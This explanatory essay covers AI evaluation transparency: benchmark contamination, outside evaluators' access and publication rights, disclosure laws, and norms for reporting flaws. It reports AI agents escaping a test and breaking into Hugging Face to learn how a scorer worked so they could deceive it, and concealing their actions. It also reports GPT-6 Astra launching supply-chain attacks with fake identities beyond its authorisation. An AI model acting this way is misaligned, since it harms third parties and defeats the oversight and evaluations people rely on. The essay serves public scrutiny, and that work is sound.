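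OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. The three were OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All of them could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case Gemini needed only the problem's identification code. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't measure how much that exposure raised any particular score.

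The same audit found that many problems were unfair. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some checks required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others tested for repairs that nobody had asked for. The faulty problems make up 16 per cent of the whole test, so a model with no inside knowledge would have had trouble scoring much above 84 per cent. The best score was already 80.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes.

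Another reason to withhold test material is that dangerous-capability evaluations can contain information that would help someone cause harm. A good set of questions about making a virus identifies the obstacles that stop beginners, and the answers explain how to overcome them. Researchers call true information that could enable harm an information hazard. Unlike old mathematics problems, which a testing organisation can publish once models have solved them all, a working method for making a pathogen remains dangerous after the test is obsolete.

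Anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's service has to send the developer the test questions and trust it not to keep or study them. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so publishing weights makes it easier to keep test questions secret. People debating whether to release weights usually don't mention this benefit.

### Who checks the questions?

OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems and the checks. If the test had been secret, its owner might still have found the faults, but readers would have seen only the scores. This is the main argument against held-out tests, and the next benchmark OpenAI recommended illustrates it.

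In February OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of memorised answers. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examined the 731 public problems, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. AI agents and a researcher together judged 200 problems broken, while human engineers working separately counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A pass rate of 80.3 per cent means 587 problems solved, but by the lower count only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the successes came from broken problems. Some broken problems had checks so lax that an incomplete repair could pass.

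OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it had an interest in which ones people use. Its published examples make the criticism of SWE-bench Verified easy to check, and it tested its own models as well as its rivals' for memorised answers. OpenAI concluded from both audits that experts should write new tests specifically for evaluating models, and in February it favoured writing them privately. Keeping the tests private would reduce memorisation but would not prevent unfair marking. The owner of a private test could publish a sample of the questions and let independent specialists inspect the rest in confidence.

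FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong when a company owns a secret test used to evaluate its own models. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2 per cent of it. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25 per cent. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the problems. An Epoch contractor protested in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this either. Fortune (2025) reported an apology from Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu.

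Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the problems. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, although the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI promised verbally not to train on the problems.

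None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath. The company had a reason not to, since it also needs to know how good its models are. Besiroglu said OpenAI fully supported keeping a separate set of problems. Hard problems by professional mathematicians are expensive, and Epoch had approached several funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. But OpenAI could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model without training on them, and its competitors could not study them without its consent.

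The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check. If a model did much better on the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI held than on these 50, that would be reason to suspect it had seen them. But a score of 25 per cent on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the check would catch gross memorisation but could easily miss a modest advantage. It was also unavailable when OpenAI announced o3's score, because the 50-problem set was unfinished.

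### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual index, scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose overall. Each indicator specifies something a developer could make public, from the sources of its training data to how it enforces its usage policy. The researchers gathered the information, scored it and then gave companies a chance to clarify their practices. They scored only disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe.

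The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year and OpenAI's fell 14.

The fall in scores probably overstates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company they scored had submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile reports for six of the 13. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Still, the researchers also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published the computing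 power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was one of the three highest scorers.

Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies. IBM, AI21 Labs and the other high-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which suggests that customers' questions may encourage disclosure more than publishing weights does. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the sample includes only five open-weight developers.

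In the index, Wan and colleagues also found that companies commonly publish evaluations but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Readers need this information to judge whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

These results describe older models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude 4 and DeepSeek on R1. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 edition as news in October 2026, but rightly warned readers that the criteria had changed.

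### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53 has required some disclosure since 1 January 2026. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish basic facts about each new model when they release it, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

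Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish a framework that explains how they define dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. They can put all this in a system card. Some incident reports and assessments of internal use go to the state in confidence.

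A summary does not have to include prompts, the number of attempts or the rule for counting cheating. A developer could probably comply by publishing the equivalent of METR's 11.3 hours without the other two estimates. However, the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not omit those estimates if doing so made its account of that risk materially misleading. That ban would not cover Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, because a score on puzzle games is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

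Developers may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is sensible for questions about pathogens, but "trade secrets" could cover much more, including the design of a harness, and the company makes the initial decision about what qualifies.

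SB 53 covers open-weight developers that meet its size thresholds. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy and modify, which describes a release of weights. A smaller company that trains a sufficiently large open-weight model has to publish only the basic facts. People who download a model and remove its refusals have no duties under the law unless they use as much computing power as a frontier developer. The law also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models. This resembles a test of marginal risk, but it compares a model with a library or a web search, not with what other models can already do.

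New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and lets them redact sensitive details. Its duties depend on the scale of the developer and its models, so publishing weights does not exempt a developer from them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety chapter agree to give regulators a detailed report on each such model. They publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Act's underlying obligations also apply to open-weight models with systemic risk. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than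 other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, rather than about how they had built or tested their models.

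## Outside evaluators and their freedom to publish

People who doubt a company's account of its closed model can test the model as ordinary customers, but a thorough test needs the company's cooperation. The company then decides much of what the testers see and may decide some of what they publish. It still has reasons to invite them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments confirm safety claims, guard against blind spots and show the public what the risks are.

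### From agreement to publication

A test starts with an agreement on what the evaluators will study and what they must keep secret. Companies often enter these agreements voluntarily, as OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it did with the American and British government testers. The agreed scope limits what the evaluators can find. Evaluators who agree to measure a model's hacking ability, for example, won't check whether the company follows its own safety rules, so they won't report violations.

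Evaluators' findings also depend on their access to the model. Through the ordinary API, they see what a customer sees, with the safeguards running. They need a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. Judging whether the model broke a rule knowingly requires its reasoning text, which it writes before acting or answering. With the weights, evaluators could also examine what happens inside the model or retrain it as an attacker might, but a closed developer has the most to lose by sharing the weights.

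Testing without safeguards can harm other people. OpenAI describes a cyber test in which UK AISI disabled the classifiers that detect and block hacking requests and gave the agents live internet access. The institute had authorised attacks only on simulated networks. It identified 19 events in which agents exceeded that authorisation, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evaluators may also have to stop testing before the company has finished changing the model. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The public learned about the flaw from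 UK AISI but had only OpenAI's word that the company had fixed it.

Before publication, the company usually reads the draft and asks the evaluators to remove confidential material. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't check that, but they know what kind of evidence is missing.

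### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, went to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) discloses the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

The evaluators agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, mostly about how the agents had acted, reasoned, cooperated and concealed their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. Readers therefore got a detailed history of the attack without an independent opinion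 on whether it could happen again. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed a much broader kind of investigation that would trace such behaviour to its causes, and accepted that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that used the shared message board. With some overlap, the total came to about 1,300, so the first two days alone would have given them roughly a fifth of the transcripts. With the added material, they expanded and revised their report significantly.

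The evaluators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but could not search the company's systems or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. The transcripts were so long that the evaluators had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

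OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators quoted more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning in a private version, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

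The redactions may matter less than a footnote in which Wijk and colleagues admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They stand by their findings, but this worry affected their drafting, editing and redactions. A company can influence evaluators who hope to be invited back even if it has no veto, and readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

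### UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published a report on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling the model out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how the institute tested whether Astra would attack targets without authorisation. In simulations, the model invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. It completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

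OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. Its launch page reported that Astra kept to its authorised target far more reliably than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, with 34 serious flags for Astra over 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. All these results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But anyone with only the launch figures would have concluded that Astra stayed within its limits better than the older model, which shows what independent publication can add.

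The institute also explained why its result is uncertain. The attacks touched no live systems, Astra ran without the classifiers meant to block such attacks, and it may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Its requests for permission received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. After UK AISI clarified the permitted targets in the instructions, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

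UK AISI was just as open about a more dramatic result in December. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run they completed, though the network's designers had not planted a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than it intended, that no security staff were watching the network, and that the safeguards were off. A company might be reluctant to publish such caveats about its own product's success, and so might an evaluator that wanted attention.

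### A review that disagreed with the company

For Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of AI speeding up AI research rather than testing a model from scratch. In May, METR (2026) published its judgment that the section on this danger did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, question framing, and other problems.

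METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material METR had seen: a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where this material had influenced its conclusions, and stated that its review contained no specific redactions requested by Anthropic. The case shows that an evaluator can see confidential evidence and still publish an unwelcome opinion. The review's main limit was that METR began with the argument Anthropic had chosen to make, so it could find weak reasoning more easily than a danger Anthropic had left out.

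### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Unlike evaluators who receive only a finished model, they could watch training, talk to staff and see how the company made decisions. Amodei said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and his company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

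The companies offered less in negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

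Companies have reason to fear that outside evaluators will pass on trade secrets. A few small organisations test models from several competing companies, and a person who has seen one company's training methods can't forget them when working with another. Evaluators already take precautions. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive material to a few people. But a trade secret may also explain a danger. If a company rewarded a model in a way that taught it to cheat, the details of the reward would interest competitors and would also be what the public most needed to know. An evaluator should at least be able to say that the company removed something and whether the omission matters.

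Anthropic accepted roughly this arrangement for METR. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits. Anthropic said that it could not veto METR's findings and that METR could publicly dispute any redaction. Anthropic also planned two lower levels of access for other evaluators, and those at the lowest level would need its approval to publish.

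Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. The letter's minimum conditions also include control over findings and protection from retaliation.

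Retaliation became an issue at OpenAI in October, when the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to speak frankly to evaluators.

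On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. thezvi collected the detailed terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

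| Evaluator and host | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk assessment teams | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
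| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and safety tests, for six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest training run using reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's because it will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

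Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitoring system often fails and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes staff less useful as sources when no document records the problem.

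In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

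These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Anthropic has come closer, but only for one evaluator, METR, and the description of METR's rights comes from Anthropic. Narrow access can still produce useful findings. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Testing open weights without permission

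Evaluators of an open-weight model don't have to negotiate access or publication terms with its developer. They can remove the model's refusals, read its reasoning, repeat a test a thousand times and publish the results without showing the developer a draft. A rival company and a government body both did so with GLM-5.3, and its developer, Z.ai, could not have stopped either. Anyone who doubts their findings can test the same weights.

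A developer can still influence what outsiders look for. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights in 2025, it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but asked who decides which risks count, since the rules favoured previously unknown flaws over familiar harms. Such rules would seriously restrict research on a closed model, but with gpt-oss, researchers could study familiar harms and publish their findings if they were willing to forgo the prize money.

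But outsiders can't use the weights to examine the filters and monitoring on a company's own service, or to find out what the company's employees and agents did with the model before release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI had never published. Even a company that released the weights of every finished product would need to let investigators into its offices to explain an incident like that.

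### A safe harbour for independent researchers

Researchers without an agreement can still study a closed model through a customer account. But testing safeguards means trying to get around them, which a company's terms of use may forbid. The company can close the account and might even sue. American researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a broad law against unauthorised access to computers.

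In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise researchers a legal and a technical "safe harbour". A company would agree not to sue over safety research done in good faith and in line with its rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. An independent body could decide who qualifies, so that the company would not choose who evaluates it.

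Companies can reasonably object that an attacker may claim to be a researcher, and that a host would have trouble protecting anyone if it couldn't act against people who made that claim. Vetting by an outside body would reduce this problem but would also exclude some people, probably those without a university affiliation or an established reputation. Alternatively, researchers could be protected from lawsuits while the company could still suspend an account temporarily and hear an appeal.

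A voluntary safe harbour covers only the companies that promise it, and they can withdraw it, while a law could protect researchers wherever it applied. Neither would give researchers raw reasoning text, internal records or a model without safeguards. A safe harbour would therefore make it safer to publish what a customer can discover, but it would not replace embedded evaluators.

### Audits by law and by promise

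An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves, while an auditor can check whether the company does what it says. As thezvi noted, none of OpenAI's four November assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. An auditor could compare the company's published safety framework with its records to see, for example, whether it ran the promised tests before a release and who approved any exceptions.

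The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The one-page accord does not explain how the auditor should work, so a signatory could apparently satisfy it by choosing a friendly firm, paying it and publishing very little. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November agreements, which at least name the assessors and describe their tasks.

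Illinois SB 315 requires audits, so a company covered by the law cannot end the scrutiny by withdrawing an invitation. Auditors with a legal mandate should also have less reason to soften a report for fear of losing access. That advantage shrinks if the company chooses and pays the auditor, because it can hire a different one next time. If an audit is confidential, a regulator may still be able to act on it, but outsiders can't judge whether the regulator should have acted.

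Compulsory audits can't improve the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results show much beyond the specific settings of a test. Even if an auditor confirms that a company ran every evaluation it promised and reported the results honestly, the model may still do something in use that those evaluations didn't cover.

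## Reporting flaws and incidents

People who test AI models sometimes find a fault that an attacker could use, and they have to decide whom to tell. People who find security flaws in ordinary software have argued over the same decision since at least the early 1990s, and even many who believed in sharing knowledge disagreed about whether to share details of these flaws. When an AI company's own model breaks into other people's computers, the company also has to decide what to disclose about damage it is responsible for.

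### Publish, wait or keep quiet

In the early 1990s, people who found a security flaw usually told the software's maker or CERT, a coordination centre that the US government had set up in 1988. CERT kept the details private until the maker had a fix, which could take many months. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws publicly, often with working code as proof. This practice became known as full disclosure.

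Its supporters assumed that some attackers already knew about any given flaw, so secrecy mainly kept users ignorant. Users who knew could at least switch off the faulty program. Supporters also thought companies repaired flaws faster when their customers were watching, and that a working demonstration stopped a company from calling a flaw theoretical. Microsoft disagreed. In 2001 its security manager Scott Culp called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for that year's worms, which had used published flaws. Most attackers can't find flaws themselves, so publishing one before a repair exists gives them a means of attack they lacked.

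Full disclosure also changed the reputation of the people who practised it. Goerzen and Coleman argue in *Wearing Many Hats*, their 2022 history of the 1990s underground, that hackers became employable as security experts partly by negotiating rules for publishing flaws openly. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle*, which announced a talk on the report, a select group also won legitimacy by working with journalists, and much of its fight was with Microsoft. By the early 2000s, Coleman and Goerzen write, hackers had shamed companies into fixing their products and helped the industry design disclosure procedures. The security specialist Adam Shostack, who was present for much of this, thinks the history captured it well, according to a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, also titled *Wearing Many Hats*. But Shostack made a career in the field, and hackers who never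 wanted one remembered the period differently.

Some of those hackers wanted nobody to publish flaws at all. They began a campaign around the turn of the century and called it Anti-Security. They came from the underground that Coleman and Golub described, where people admired break-ins and guarded their own secrets. They argued that published attack code ended up with unskilled people who used it for mass vandalism, and that security companies used the resulting fear to sell firewalls and audits. They also had a selfish reason, since a hacker could spend months finding a flaw and then lose the use of it once everyone repaired it. In 2009 people using the movement's name broke into the image-hosting site ImageShack and replaced pictures there with their manifesto.

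The underground and Microsoft agreed that arming unskilled attackers was dangerous. But Microsoft wanted to hear about flaws so it could fix them. Anti-Security kept flaws secret, which left every user exposed to anyone who already knew about them.

### Google's 90 days

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a repair or a deadline, depending on the policy. Project Zero, a Google team formed in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, has the best-known deadline. It gives makers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Without a deadline, a maker could delay publication forever by never finishing the repair.

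Google has changed its disclosure rules several times. From 2020 it waited the full 90 days to publish a flaw even if the maker repaired it sooner, because it wanted more thorough repairs and more time for users to install them. The Record (2021) reported the next version, in which Google waits 30 more days to publish the details if the maker repairs the flaw in time, since large companies can need weeks to update their computers. Willis (2025) announced a trial, begun in July 2025, in which Google publishes the maker's name, the affected product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw, but nothing about how the flaw works. One purpose is to alert companies that build the maker's code into their own products, so that they are ready to pass on the repair. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier said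 he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

By early 2020 makers were fixing 97.7 per cent of Project Zero's reports within the 90-day deadline, according to Google's figures in Security Magazine. The deadline probably helped, but a report from Google is also hard to ignore, and a lone researcher might wait longer for a fix. Deadlines can also do harm. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft complained that Google had put customers at risk for the sake of a rule. Google also had little to lose from a rival's embarrassment.

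### What counts as a repair in AI

Researchers have applied the 90-day deadline to a language model. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. OpenAI could block the kind of request they had used, but the researchers warned that this would not remove the underlying weakness, because the model would still have the text memorised.

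The rules for reporting software flaws are hard to apply to AI mainly because neither the finder nor the developer can easily tell whether a model's flaw is fixed. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can usually show that the old attack no longer works, but training a model to resist an attack may only make it succeed less often. If an attack worked in 30 per cent of attempts before the training and in 1 per cent afterwards, someone who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The finder and the developer will therefore disagree about whether the finder may publish.

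A flaw found in one AI model may also affect other companies' models that the finder never tested. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks developed on open-weight models could get past the safeguards of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When a software flaw is in a component that many programs share, users can often look up which programs contain it. With AI, the finder may have to test dozens of models to learn whom to warn. The first company to fix its model may also reveal the flaw to people attacking the others.

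Published weights cause a third difficulty, because the developer can't fix downloaded copies. Waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw is still useful if the flaw harms the person running the model, as a hidden backdoor would, but it achieves little if the flaw lets that person harm others. Publishing the full method may do little harm if anyone can already strip out the model's refusals. Publishing it is far more serious if the method gets help with a pathogen that no other available model provides.

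Project Zero's early notices suggest a reasonable rule for flaws with no complete repair. The finder could publish which models are affected, how serious the flaw is and when the developers learned of it, and give the working method only to people who need it for a repair. Outsiders would have to trust the finder's account, as they do with held-out tests, but they would know which models to be careful with.

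### A reporting system for AI flaws

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a year after they proposed a safe harbour. Their definition of "flaw" includes safety problems and other undesirable effects as well as security vulnerabilities. A model that gives dangerous medical advice has a flaw in this sense even if nobody attacks it.

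Many companies already pay for reports of conventional security flaws, but someone who finds that a chatbot behaves badly may have nowhere suitable to send the evidence. The proposals begin with a standard form, on which the finder would record which systems and versions have the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policy it breaks and whom it could affect. Finders would also follow agreed rules of conduct, so that companies could tell responsible testing from an attack. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept this wider range of problems and protect finders from legal action.

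The last part of the proposal is shared infrastructure, including a central body that would pass reports to every developer, host or other party that might be affected. This would address flaws that many models share. It would also create a store of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to read, and somebody would have to decide which developers are trustworthy enough to receive the reports. A small company that hosts fine-tuned models needs warnings as much as OpenAI does, but reports will leak sooner if more companies receive them.

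A report can also be about safeguards that are too strict. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentioned that the company was sending the developers concerned its complaint about the safeguards that had hindered its defence in July. This kind of complaint has no close equivalent in software, and a disclosure programme designed only to find ways past safeguards would have no category for it.

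None of this settles when a company should tell the public that its model has caused trouble. Secrecy can protect users while the company fixes a flaw that researchers have reported. But delay is much harder to defend when a model has broken into somebody's computers, because the owner may need to change passwords and check for damage at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. The victim was the first to tell the public.

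| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
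| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that the agents also used accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the agents' message board at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Most of these dates come from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face published its own technical account in late July. (Forlini gives the 29th, but OpenAI had linked to it the day before.)

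Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after its height, before finishing its investigation. It described the kind of system the attackers had entered and the data they had reached, advised users to replace their access tokens, and promised to contact affected customers directly. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. This quick disclosure may have led OpenAI to discover what had happened, since OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day and found the evidence three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of models escaping from their test environments.

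OpenAI told the public a day after it found out. OpenAI (2026) rightly called its findings preliminary, since one turned out to be misleading. It said that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. This matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers would not have removed their main reason for breaking in. But if OpenAI had waited for the full explanation, Hugging Face would have had to guess who its attacker was until late August.

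OpenAI did not name the four other services in its July update, though it promised to notify their owners. According to Forlini, its August report left out the instructions it had given the agents and the examples of their messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. The report was also less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems. Some omissions may have protected other companies, but publishing the agents' instructions seems less likely to have endangered anyone. The outside investigation, whose scope OpenAI had agreed in advance, covered about a week. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure had continued after that week ended.

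### The Medicare portal

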